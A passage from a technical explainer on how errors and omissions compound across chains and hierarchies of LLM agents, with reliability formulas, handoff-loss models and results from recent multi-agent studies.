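0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8²⁰ = 0.90

The product rule with e = 0.02 gives a success probability of 0.67, which is too low because the errors are concentrated in the few tasks that would have failed anyway. For any mixture of error rates, applying the rule to the average rate never overestimates the chance of success. This follows from Jensen's inequality, because (1 − e)ⁿ is a convex function of e and so its average over several values of e is at least its value at the average e.

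The result extends beyond mixtures of tasks. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance that a whole chain succeeds is always

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × …

If errors are positively associated, success so far never makes the next step less likely to succeed. Each factor in the product is then at least 1 − e, so the chain's probability of success is at least (1 − e)ⁿ. The chain also cannot succeed more often than its least reliable step. For 20 steps that each have an average error rate of 0.02, the chain's probability of success therefore lies between 0.67 and 0.98.

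An error at one step can also make errors at other steps less likely, though this is probably less common. If exactly one of fifty annual reports contains a misprint and the worker uses twenty of them chosen at random, one per step, each step has an error rate of 0.02, but at most one step can be wrong. The chain succeeds with probability 1 − 20/50 = 0.60, slightly below the 0.67 obtained by multiplying the steps' success rates. No dependence between steps can make it lower, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the steps' error rates.

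Clustering can also make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant within every task. In the mixture of easy and hard tasks, the chance of an error at the first step is 2%. After ten steps without an error, the task is probably an easy one, so the chance of an error at the next step is only 0.24%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that METR's curves of success against task length cannot rule out a constant hazard within each task. A curve whose hazard appears to decline could come from tasks with constant hazards, or even rising ones. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these cases. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a task both last t minutes equals the chance that one run lasts 2t minutes, and this still holds when averaged over easy and hard tasks. The curve for two successes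 should therefore match the curve for one success at double the length. If the hazard falls during a task, the matching length for one success is more than double, and if the hazard rises, it is less than double.

Zhao applied this test to the individual runs in two METR data releases. No model's 95% interval lay entirely above a doubling, so the runs gave no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. The intervals for the five leading models in the older release lay entirely below a doubling, which suggests rising hazards. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR obtained the human times. The test assumes, among other things, that difficulty is distributed the same way among short and long tasks. Zhao also notes that the apparent rise could mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs.

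METR's tasks differ in difficulty, as did the software problems in Bjarnason and colleagues' tests. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the outcomes had been independent. When estimating a chain's success rate, it is safer to measure e separately for easy and hard tasks, calculate (1 − e)ⁿ for each, and average the results.

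### LeCun's argument against long generations

In a 2023 dispute over whether language models could produce long correct texts, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the product rule to argue that they could not. His slide was headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. If each token has probability e of leading the text away from any correct answer, and the model cannot recover, a text of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At e = 0.01, that is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000.

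Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply that most tokens hardly matter. Grammar or the preceding words largely determine them, and a poor choice of synonym does no lasting harm. They cite a measurement in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context, and they treat these as the key tokens. If k of the n tokens are key, then

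P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and of all others. With e_key = 0.01 and no errors elsewhere, a text of 1,000 tokens with 90 key ones is right 40% of the time.

That is a large improvement, but if 9% of tokens are key at every length, success still falls exponentially, though about eleven times more slowly. For reliability to level off in long texts, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

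LeCun's arithmetic was correct, but error rates turned out to be much lower than 1% per token, and models can sometimes recover from mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues let models reason before giving a single answer, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers from the dictionary with at least 80% accuracy. Under the product rule, this implies an effective error rate of about one in 10,000 additions, after any corrections the model made along the way. Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432 additions at the same threshold, which implies a rate of about one in 1,900.

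When agents delegate, the n in the formula should count the decisions that can make the result wrong. Counting tokens or tool calls instead will overstate the length of the chain, unless the error rate is also measured per token or per tool call.

### Answers passed from agent to agent

A chain can also consist of agents that each rewrite the previous agent's answer, so every handoff can both repair errors and add them. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three, on ten topics that included DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The agents were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B, and each saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and also had a language model judge them. They combined the results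 into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, which rises as more of an answer lacks factual support.

| | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 |
| Hallucination score, three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 |
| Factual accuracy, two agents | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Factual accuracy, three agents | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by about a third in the longer chains, though under the product rule it should have risen. Accuracy, meaning how well the claims agreed with reference facts, also fell slightly. Later agents removed some unsupported claims but also lost some correct details.

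Part of the improvement came from the order of the models. GPT-5.3 has the same average score as the first agents, and LLaMA-3-70B has the same average as the third agents. Evidently each model always had the same position in the main experiment, so a lower score at the end could just mean that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims.

A further test ran the three models in all six orders, which helps separate the two explanations. The final score was lowest (0.263) when LLaMA came last and highest (0.338) when GPT-5.3 came last. But the two orders ending with GPT-5.3 averaged 0.332, compared with 0.418 when GPT-5.3 wrote the first answer. Comparing GPT-5.3 only with itself, the chain therefore lowered the score by about 0.09, a little more than half the 0.15 fall in the main experiment. Accuracy in those two orders was 0.79, the same as for GPT-5.3's first answers.

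Jamshidi and colleagues also tracked individual claims from one agent to the next. Averaged over the two handoffs, the receiving agent corrected 35% of the claims, left 21% as unsupported as before, and made 7% worse. It deleted 11%, and it introduced errors into or needlessly removed another 4% that had been correct. These figures suggest a repair rate of roughly a third per handoff, higher than the 0.2 in the numerical example. We can't calculate e from them because the tally omits correct claims that stayed correct.

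Based on the accuracy figures, about 21% of the first agents' claims were wrong. If each agent corrected 35% of the wrong claims it received and accuracy still failed to improve, the two-state chain implies that each agent also made at least 9% of the right claims wrong. This estimate is rough because the accuracy measure excludes deleted claims, and because the "corrected" label depends on the same automatic scoring that produced the hallucination score.

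## How errors and omissions add up across a tree of workers

In the example system, the twenty workers are all right with probability 0.98²⁰ = 0.668, and the five leads and the merge all go right with probability 0.99⁶ = 0.941. The table of release years needs both, so it is entirely right with probability

0.668 × 0.941 = 0.63

More than a third of tables contain an error, although no step fails more than 2% of the time. Even if the workers never made a mistake, the leads and the orchestrator would still introduce errors into about 6% of tables, so improving the workers alone cannot raise the share of correct tables above 0.941.

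The same count works for any tree. With fan-out b at every level and depth d, there are N = bᵈ workers, and the number of instances that delegate is

1 + b + b² + … + bᵈ⁻¹ = (N − 1)/(b − 1)

If each worker has error rate e_w and each delegating instance has error rate e_m when it merges what it receives, then

P(all right) = (1 − e_w)^N × (1 − e_m)^((N − 1)/(b − 1))

Trees with a small fan-out need many more merges. Suppose 64 workers each have e_w = 0.02 and every merge has e_m = 0.01. Everything is right 27% of the time with one orchestrator directly above all the workers, and 25% of the time with eight leads in between. A fan-out of two requires six levels of delegation and 63 merges, which lowers the figure to 15%. This comparison favours the flat tree because it assumes that merging 64 reports is no harder than merging two.

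When one worker takes on several jobs, the same number of decisions must still be correct. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) varies the number of workers in a system that works out value-added tax, but every case needs five correct decisions, including the jurisdiction and the rate. According to the paper, a wrong classification at the start can bias the other four decisions, so their errors are rarely independent.

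### Which component to improve first

*Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides by Rausand, describes several measures that reliability engineers use to rank components. Birnbaum's measure is the system's reliability when a component works minus its reliability when that component fails. A series system fails whenever any component fails, so the measure is the product of the other components' reliabilities. In the example, it is 0.641 for one worker and 0.635 for the merge. Multiplying it by the component's error rate gives the improvement potential, which is the gain in system reliability from making that component perfect. This is 0.013 for one worker and 0.006 for one lead or the merge.

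In practice, all twenty workers run the same model with similar instructions, so a better model or search tool changes all of them together. It therefore makes more sense to compare whole groups than individual workers, starting from the baseline of 0.629.

| Group | Chance of a correct table if its error rate halves | Chance if it never errs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 workers | 0.770 | 0.941 |
| 5 leads | 0.645 | 0.661 |
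| Merge | 0.632 | 0.635 |

The weights introduced earlier give the same ranking with less arithmetic. The workers contribute 20 × 0.0202 = 0.404 of a total weight of 0.464, or 87%. For a 90% chance of a correct table, the total weight can be at most 0.105. The leads and the merge account for 0.060 of that, which leaves 0.045 for the twenty workers, so each could err only about 0.23% of the time, a ninth of the assumed rate. A 95% target allows a total of only 0.051, so the leads or the merge would have to improve as well.

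Rausand suggests ranking components from rough estimates first, then putting most of the effort into getting good data on the important ones. Here that means measuring the workers' error rate carefully and accepting a rougher estimate for the merge. Rausand also warns that Birnbaum's definition assumes independent components, so it does not hold when one cause can disable several of them.

### All right, mostly right, or right enough

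This calculation counts a table with one wrong year as a failure, but many readers would still find it useful. They might care more about the expected share of years that are right, or the chance that at least a certain number are right. Both can differ greatly from the chance that every year is right.

The expected share is the average, over all entries, of the probability that an entry is right. Each entry passes through one worker, one lead and the merge, and errors in other branches don't touch it. If every mistake by a lead or by the orchestrator ruined all the entries it was handling, the share would be 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.960. If each such mistake ruined only one entry, the share would be

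0.98 × (1 − 0.01/4) × (1 − 0.01/20) = 0.977

The reader can therefore expect between 19.2 and 19.5 correct years out of twenty, although the system gets the whole table right 63% of the time. Doubling the number of books and leads wouldn't change the expected share of correct years in each branch, but would lower the chance of a perfect table to about 40%. The expected share also doesn't depend on whether the workers err independently, because averages add up the same way whether or not the errors coincide.

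For a minimum number of correct parts, the binomial formula applies. If n workers each have error rate e and err independently, the probability that at least m of them are right is

P(at least m right) = Σ n!/(i! (n − i)!) × (1 − e)ⁱ × eⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

The factorials count the ways to choose which i workers are right. For at least 19 of the 20 workers, only two terms matter:

0.98²⁰ + 20 × 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹ = 0.668 + 0.272 = 0.940

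Tolerating one wrong year raises the workers' success rate from 67% to 94%. If the leads and the merge must still make no mistakes, the overall success rate is 0.940 × 0.941 = 0.885.

The formula also applies one level up. A lead and its four workers produce a correct list for their genre with probability 0.98⁴ × 0.99 = 0.913. The probability that at least four of the five lists are correct is then 0.937, which falls to 0.927 after the merge.

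*Binomial Distribution And The “k-out-of-n” Case*, a NASA note by Adams, applies the formula to a rescue that needs six of eight helicopters, each with a reliability of 0.8. It gives the probability of success as 0.797 and adds that this ignores causes that could ground several helicopters together. Such causes can raise or lower the result. If the twenty workers always failed together, the chance of at least 19 correct years would rise from 94% to 98%, but the chance of at least 15 would fall from near certainty to 98%.

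The measures can differ widely in experiments with large tables. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 requests, such as one for a list of every Taylor Swift concert since 2010, which takes 533 rows. The correct answers average about 940 entries for the English requests and 2,000 for the Chinese ones, and a table fails if even one entry is wrong, missing or extra. The best system in 2025 produced a perfect table 5.1% of the time, while people working alone did so 20% of the time.

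*Web2BigTable* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported 38.5% for an orchestrator with up to ten workers. Its F1 score was 80% for single entries and 64% for complete rows. F1 combines precision (the share of returned entries that are right) with recall (the share of required entries that the system found).

Independent errors could not produce this combination, because even 99% accuracy on each of a table's 940 entries would make fewer than one table in 10,000 perfect. The errors must be concentrated in some of the tables, and those tables must have averaged about 68% to bring the overall score down to 80%.

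Huang and colleagues also removed parts of their system one at a time. The share of perfect tables fell to 7.0% without the strategies for dividing tasks that the orchestrator had learned from 20 practice requests, to 27.5% without the notes that workers shared, and to 33.0% without the workers' ability to add to their skills. A better orchestrator may also be the remedy in the example, even though the workers account for most of the risk there, because their error rate includes mistakes caused by misleading briefs.

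### Findings that never reach the orchestrator

If a request names twenty books and asks for the year of each, the orchestrator can see when a year is missing. But if it asks for every novel that won a certain prize, the orchestrator has no list to check against and can't tell from the results whether a novel was left out. Wong and colleagues found that recall was well below precision in all their tests, and identified omissions as the main obstacle.

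Better record-keeping helps. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a map of filled and missing entries outside the agents' contexts, and the orchestrator assigns workers to the missing ones. On the *WideSearch* requests, its recall was 79.7%, compared with 74.2% for the best alternative, and precision was practically the same. Each figure comes from the best of three runs, so average performance would be lower.

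Reports are short by design, so omissions are hard to avoid. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions of programming work. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. On average, the reports left out 91% of the actions. But most actions are not findings, so this figure is a poor measure of how much useful information is lost.

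Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, offers a model of that loss. Suppose a task needs N findings, such as facts or test results, and an agent that receives b items keeps any one of them in its summary with probability

r(b) = C × b^(−δ)

C is the chance of keeping a finding that arrives alone, and δ determines how quickly the chance of keeping each finding falls as more arrive together. An agent that works alone receives all N findings and keeps an average of N × C × N^(−δ) = C × N^(1−δ) of them.

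Now arrange the agents in k tiers. The orchestrator counts as a tier, so k is one more than the depth. If every agent receives b items, then bᵏ = N, and a finding must survive k summaries to reach the final answer:

r(b)ᵏ = Cᵏ × b^(−kδ) = Cᵏ × N^(−δ)

The agents in the lowest tier must also have worked on the right thing. There are k − 1 briefs between the orchestrator and a worker, and μ is the probability that a brief leads to the intended work. In a failure described in *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator building a contract-review program had the name of the field in which attachments would arrive, but left it out when it delegated the coding. The worker guessed three other names, so the finished program never received the contract.

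Multiplying the N findings by their chance of survival and by the chance that all the briefs succeed gives the yield, Y, the expected number of findings in the final answer:

Y = Cᵏ × μᵏ⁻¹ × N^(1−δ)

The last factor is the same for every tree. Smaller contexts are less crowded, but a finding must pass through more of them, and under this formula the two effects cancel exactly. Each additional tier multiplies the yield by Cμ, which cannot exceed 1, so a hierarchy never delivers more findings than a single agent.

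The cancellation depends on the shape of r(b). If agents lost items only when given more than eight, 64 findings could pass through two tiers without loss, while a single agent reading all 64 would drop some. Rong He therefore recommends using the widest fan-out at which summaries remain nearly lossless.

### Measuring the losses

To estimate δ, Rong He used records of 600 runs in which a research agent answered questions from six public collections. Each search returned about ten results, and the agent chose which to open. An agent that found four times as many sources opened only 2.3 times as many. Hard questions could have increased both the number found and the number opened, so Rong He also tracked 98,768 individual web addresses and compared those found when the agent had a similar number of pages still to open.

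When the agent had six to twelve pages still to open, it eventually used 11.5% of the addresses that arrived when it had seen 5 to 15 sources, but only 3.0% of those that arrived when it had seen more than 250. The estimated δ was 0.34 (95% interval 0.30 to 0.38). Counting only the addresses cited in the final answer gave a similar estimate of 0.40.

The estimate of C came from what the agent wrote immediately after a search in the same runs. A result counted as kept if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. The agent kept the result in 57.1% of the 550 cases where the search returned only one, so C = 0.571.

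The model applies this measurement to every tier, but it was taken at only one kind of step, and a search result is very different from a worker's finished report. The calculation also counts results the agent had no use for as losses. In addition, C and δ use different definitions of keeping an item. For the median of about 126 sources per run, the formula predicts that a single agent keeps 14, whereas the median number of pages opened was 8.

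*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) provides independent evidence that handoffs lose information. It found a loss in all six models tested when an agent had to pass on rules it had worked out for itself. It also separates the effect of one handoff from that of several in succession, whereas using a constant C means assuming that the effect is the same at each step.

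For μ, Rong He turned to MAST-Data, a collection of 1,642 runs from seven multi-agent frameworks in which annotators had labelled the failures. The relevant label is "inter-agent misalignment", which *ToMAS* (2026) defines as failing to track, interpret or respond correctly to other agents' roles, knowledge or intentions. The label applies to a whole run, so the rate per brief has to come from a formula:

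P(misaligned run) = 1 − (1 − α) × μʰ

Here h is the number of handoffs in the run, and α is a baseline failure rate that differs between frameworks. Fitting this to the 1,012 usable runs gave μ = 0.939, which means about one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

That estimate relies mostly on one framework, Magentic, because it was the only one where misalignment clearly rose with the number of handoffs. In three of the five frameworks, the number of handoffs hardly varied. Runs that go wrong also tend to loop and accumulate handoffs, which makes each brief look worse than it is. The misalignment label also covers more than bad briefs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists subtypes that include restarting a conversation, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. When Rong He counted only ignored input and drifting from the task, μ rose to 0.977.

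With the main estimates, Cμ = 0.536, so two tiers keep about 54% of the findings a single agent would keep, three tiers keep about 29%, and four tiers keep about 15%.

These constants don't suit every kind of delegation. For the twenty books and three tiers, the formula predicts that only about 1.2 of the years reach the table. Yet the delegating systems that Stojanovska and colleagues tested, which had one tier fewer, got 77% of older facts right. A research agent can ignore most of what it finds, whereas a lead with four books has an obvious place for each of four years, so its summary loses almost nothing. The model fits open-ended research better, where nobody knows in advance how many findings there should be.

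### What depth protects

If tiers only lose findings, why have more than one? Rong He's answer is that the orchestrator's context lasts for the whole task, while a worker's context disappears when the worker finishes. A mistake that enters the orchestrator's context stays there. A single agent takes in all N findings, but an orchestrator at the top of k tiers reads only N^(1/k) summaries. If each item it reads is wrong with probability ε, its context stays free of errors with probability

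(1 − ε)^(N^(1/k))

Multiplying this by the yield gives a score for each number of tiers. The scores below are for 100 findings and ε = 0.02.

| Tiers | Findings kept | Items the orchestrator reads | Chance that none is wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9 | 100 | 0.13 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 10 | 0.82 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.94 | 1.7 |

Going from one tier to two removes 90 of the 100 items from the orchestrator's context, which outweighs the lost findings. Adding a third tier removes only five more and loses almost half the remaining yield. The best number of tiers therefore grows slowly with the number of findings, to three for 10,000 and four for a million. Using error rates and task sizes from real coding sessions, Rong He calculates that two tiers are best for the median session and three for the largest 1%.

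This protection rests on the strong assumption that a summary of ten findings is no more likely to be wrong than a single finding, which would require workers to filter out their own mistakes. If a summary were wrong whenever any of its ten findings was, its error rate would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.18. All ten summaries would then be right with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 0.13, the same as for a single agent, and the second tier would give no protection. The example system fits this second case, since the lead passes on a wrong year unchanged.

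### Comparison with real sessions

Rong He compared the model with 7,244 sessions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agent delegated work in only 563 of them, or 7.8%. When it did, it usually started one worker, and no worker delegated further. According to the score based on yield and errors, 70% of the sessions should have had at least two tiers, nine times the actual share.

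Adding the cost of tokens brings the prediction closer. A single agent rereads its growing context at every round, and its token cost rose roughly as the number of rounds to the power 1.39. A hierarchy has shorter contexts and can run more searches for the same money. Rong He estimates that, ignoring the risk of a contaminated context, two tiers deliver more than one at equal cost once a task has over 403 findings. About 4.5% of the sessions were that large, though other plausible values of the constants give shares from 0.7% to 11.3%. That range includes 7.8% but is too wide to test the prediction well.

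The similar total also doesn't mean that the agents chose well. They delegated mostly early in a session, and were no more likely to delegate as their context filled. Doubling the volume of tool results multiplied the odds of delegating by 0.969. Long sessions without delegation may never have needed it, which would bias this figure downward.

Adding the risk of contamination back into the model makes the fit much worse. If ε equals the rate at which tools visibly failed in these sessions, about 4.6%, two tiers become worthwhile at 15 findings, and nearly every session should delegate. To match the share of sessions that actually delegated, ε would have to be below 0.01%. Rong He doubts that silent errors are that rare and suspects that the formula is wrong, because it treats one wrong item as the failure of the whole task.

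If a wrong item instead spoils only itself, the expected share of correct items is 1 − ε with any number of tiers, so apart from cost a single agent is always best. Whether a hierarchy is better in the model therefore depends on whether the user needs every item to be right or only most of them.

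## When splitting a task lowers the error rate

Language models tend to get less accurate as their context grows, so an instance with a fresh context may err less often than one that has been working for a hundred steps. Delegation can then lower the error rate, but the new instance lacks any information that the brief or summary leaves out. He's model doesn't capture this benefit because it gives every item the same chance of being wrong, however much the agent has already read. Anchan and Sen modeled the trade-off for long chains of steps and tested their model with a small language model.

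### A chain with a growing context

In their example, an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. The task statement is c₀ = 1,000 tokens long, and each transaction adds k = 400 tokens to the context, so a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context at step t.

As before, each step has a weight of −ln(1 − e), and the weights add up along the chain. Anchan and Sen write the weight as g and use h for the loss at a handoff. In the simplest version of their model, g rises in a straight line with the context length c:

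g(c) = g₀ + λc

With g₀ = 0.002 and λ = 0.000005, the single agent's error rate is 5% at transaction 22 and 19% at transaction 100. Anchan and Sen chose these values because they are plausible, and did not measure them.

In a split chain, each agent handles m transactions, writes a summary of s = 300 tokens and hands over to a new agent. The new agent's i-th step has a context of c₀ + s + ki tokens, so the error rate drops back to about 1%. Each handoff adds h = 0.02 to the total weight for information missing from the summary. The model assumes that both systems get the same amount of reasoning per step and that steps of a given context length fail independently.

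### How long the task must be

Suppose a new agent takes over after every transaction (m = 1). From the second step on, the single agent has k(t − 1) − s more tokens in its context than a new agent would have, which adds λ(k(t − 1) − s) to the weight of step t. The split chain has an extra weight of h instead. Adding up the differences from step 2 to the last step, L, gives the advantage of splitting:

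(L − 1) × (λkL/2 − λs − h)

This is positive if

L > 2(h + λs)/(λk)

For the ledger, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so splitting first gives a higher success rate at 22 transactions. Handoffs reduce the risk of error from transaction 12 onward, but the chain needs ten more transactions to offset the earlier handoffs, which increased it. At 22 transactions, the split chain succeeds 52.2% of the time and the single agent 51.7%. At 100 transactions, the rates are 4.8% and 0.002%.

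### How many steps each agent should do

Handing over after every transaction is wasteful. A single handoff halfway already lowers the error rate on a ledger of eight transactions. The second agent does four steps with 1,300 fewer tokens in its context, which reduces the weight by 4 × 0.0065 = 0.026, more than the 0.02 that the handoff adds.

To find the best number of steps per agent, compare the two costs that depend on m. Over m steps, the growing context adds λk(1 + 2 + … + m), or λk(m + 1)/2 per step on average. The handoff adds h/m per step. In a long task, their sum is smallest when

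m = √(2h/(λk))

For the ledger this is √20, or about 4.5 transactions. The table shows the model's success rates for a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 49 | 11.9% |
| 5 | 19 | 16.2% |
| 10 | 9 | 12.1% |
| 20 | 4 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.002% |

Because of the square root, quadrupling the handoff loss only doubles the best number of steps. A longer summary reduces the handoff loss because it omits less, but it takes up space in the next agent's context. If each agent does one step, the best summary length is where one more token would reduce the handoff loss by exactly λ.

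Real error rates can't rise in a straight line forever. If the curve levels off, Anchan and Sen prove that some split eventually beats the single agent if and only if a fresh agent's total saving over an arbitrarily long run exceeds h. The saving at each step can be small. In one of their examples, agents that do one step each never beat the single agent, but agents that do two steps each beat it on every task of 28 steps or more. If the error rate doesn't depend on context length, as with the arithmetic in their padded-context pilot, a fresh agent saves nothing and the single agent is always at least as good.

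The same trade-off applies to tasks with separate branches, such as the twenty books. In the example system, each worker sees only its own searches, but the leads and the merge add errors, which bring the total weight to 0.464, or 0.0232 per book. A single agent that looked up all twenty books and wrote the table without further mistakes would do worse than the hierarchy if its average error rate per book exceeded about 2.3%, slightly more than the workers' 2%. But Anchan and Sen point out that a single agent gets the same benefit if it clears its context between branches. The gain comes from managing the context, which doesn't require a second agent.

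### Measuring the handoff loss

An obvious way to measure h is to run the same steps twice, once with the full record in context and once from a summary, and compare the error rates. But a summary removes information and shortens the context at the same time, and the two effects work in opposite directions. Anchan and Sen's definition separates them:

h = (weight from the summary − weight from the full record) + (weight that the shorter context should have saved)

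The last term comes from a separate measurement of how the error rate changes with context length. The handoff loss is therefore the part of the summary's effect that context length does not explain.

They applied this definition to ledgers with an opening balance of 50,000 and six kinds of transaction: deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds, releases and reversals. A release returns the amount of an earlier hold, and a reversal undoes an earlier deposit or withdrawal. Both include only the identifier of that earlier entry, which is three to twelve steps back, so the agent must find the amount in its context or in the note it received. They added filler text without digits to bring each transaction to about 400 tokens.

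The model, gpt-oss-20b, processed 100 ledgers at each of three lengths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The single agent worked through each ledger in one long conversation. The split system processed the same ledgers but started a new conversation every five transactions, with a note from the previous agent listing the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. The main score leaves out fees, because a wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. A ledger passed if every non-fee transaction moved the balance by the right amount and every note carried over the balance unchanged.

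The single agent's 17,000 steps gave the curve, part of which appears here.

| Tokens in context | Error rate per step, without fees |
|---|---|
| 0–2,000 | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 4.9% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 6.6% |
| 13,000–16,000 | 12.9% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 22.7% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 54.8% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 68.2% |

Factors other than length also contribute to this rise. The model reasoned for longer as its context grew, and 5.1% of the single agent's calls hit the limit of 512 tokens per step, which usually counted as an error. Without those calls, the rate in the last row is 59.9%. The curve also includes any self-conditioning on the agent's earlier mistakes.

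A test on another 100 ledgers measured the handoff loss, h. The model processed the first twelve transactions of each ledger, then did the next five twice, once continuing in the same conversation and once starting from a note of at most 300 tokens. It got 5.2% of the scored steps wrong in the same conversation and 2.0% wrong from the note, so the note reduced the total weight of those steps by 0.146. According to the curve, the shorter context alone should have reduced it by 0.172, so the information missing from the note added 0.026. One note in a hundred also failed to preserve the balance, which adds 0.010 and brings h to 0.036. With a limit of 100 tokens h was 0.077, and with 900 tokens it was 0.015.

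These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval around 0.036 runs from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data do not show that the handoff did any harm.

### Predicted and observed success

Anchan and Sen used the curve and the handoff loss to calculate how often each system should get a whole ledger right.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Split, predicted | Split, observed |
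|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split system did better than the single agent at every ledger length, by 19, 18 and 11 percentage points, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.014 for the shortest ledgers and lower for the others). It also reached the right final balance more often, in 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent. The split system still did better at every length when ledgers in which either system hit the token limit were excluded.

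Every prediction was within nine points of the observed result. This is a weak test for the single agent, because the curve came from the same runs. The agent did slightly better than predicted on the two shorter lengths, as expected if errors cluster on hard ledgers. The comparison for the split system is more informative because its prediction did not use its own results, although Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs had finished.

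The experiment did not test the predicted crossover at 10 transactions (uncertainty range 6 to 27), because the shortest ledgers had 20. The model's prediction that a single agent does better on short ledgers is therefore untested, and a rule that always favoured splitting would have predicted the same three winners. The best number of steps per agent is also untested. With the measured values, the formula gives 4.8, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand, but they tried no other number. Both measurements come from one small language model on one task, and a model that handles long contexts better would have a later crossover.

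The two systems had the same allowance per step but used different numbers of tokens overall. On the shortest ledgers, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, and almost all of the extra tokens were in notes. On the longest ledgers, they generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as many tokens as the split system because it reread its whole conversation at every step.

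### The case for a single agent

The ledger results seem to contradict a theorem. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, prove that one agent with all the information can do at least as well as a group that passes messages. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages derived from C that reach whichever agent gives the answer. The data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory, then says that

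I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The lowest error rate that anyone could achieve from C is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from M. The reason is simple: anyone who has C could write the messages too, and then answer from them in the same way.

This result describes the best possible use of C, so it applies to a language model only under what Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". *PACE* (2026) likewise gives two conditions for the bound: the total number of reasoning tokens is fixed, and the single agent's reasoning does not degrade in longer contexts.

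Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. They used four models and gave every system the same limit on reasoning tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best multi-agent design, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over the best multi-agent design shrank to 0.3 points. With only 100 tokens, the debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason within that limit.

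They also deliberately damaged the context. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random words, the single agent still did better than a chain of agents, but at 70% the chain was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect, but when they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent still did better. These results show that a chain can overtake a single agent when the context is damaged in some ways. They don't show how long an ordinary task would have to be for this to happen, because the damage was added artificially and didn't build up as the agent worked.

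Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version. Their network can have any arrangement of agents without loops, and individual agents can bring in new information from tools. If E is all the information that enters from outside and V(E) is the lowest expected loss that any decision rule could achieve with E, then

expected loss of the network ≥ V(E)

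The ideal decision maker in this comparison sees everything that any agent sees and has unlimited capacity to use it. If twenty workers each read several web pages, the ideal decision maker has read every page. A real single agent would have to fit all those pages into one context, which may lower its accuracy.

Ao and colleagues also calculate the loss from communication. If a message M replaces the full record H, and a logarithmic score rates the final probabilities, the loss is I(Y; H | M), the information about the answer Y that is in H but missing from M. These losses add up along a chain of handoffs, as h does in Anchan and Sen's model. But Ao and colleagues assume that the recipient makes ideal use of the message, whereas h measures what a particular model does with it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) calls the need to compress shared context into messages a "coordination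 tax".

This loss can be large. On 200 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 mini scored 90.7% alone, but 41.2%, 43.5% and 22.5% when the questions passed through two, three and five agents. Guessing would give 25%. This was an extreme form of delegation, because only the first agent saw the question, and in the three-agent relay it was told to analyse the question without answering it. The message format also mattered. On 50 questions with three agents, accuracy was 58.1% when the agents passed on prose and 75.2% when they passed on a probability for each option. h can be close to zero when the message fully records a simple state, such as the disk positions in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle.

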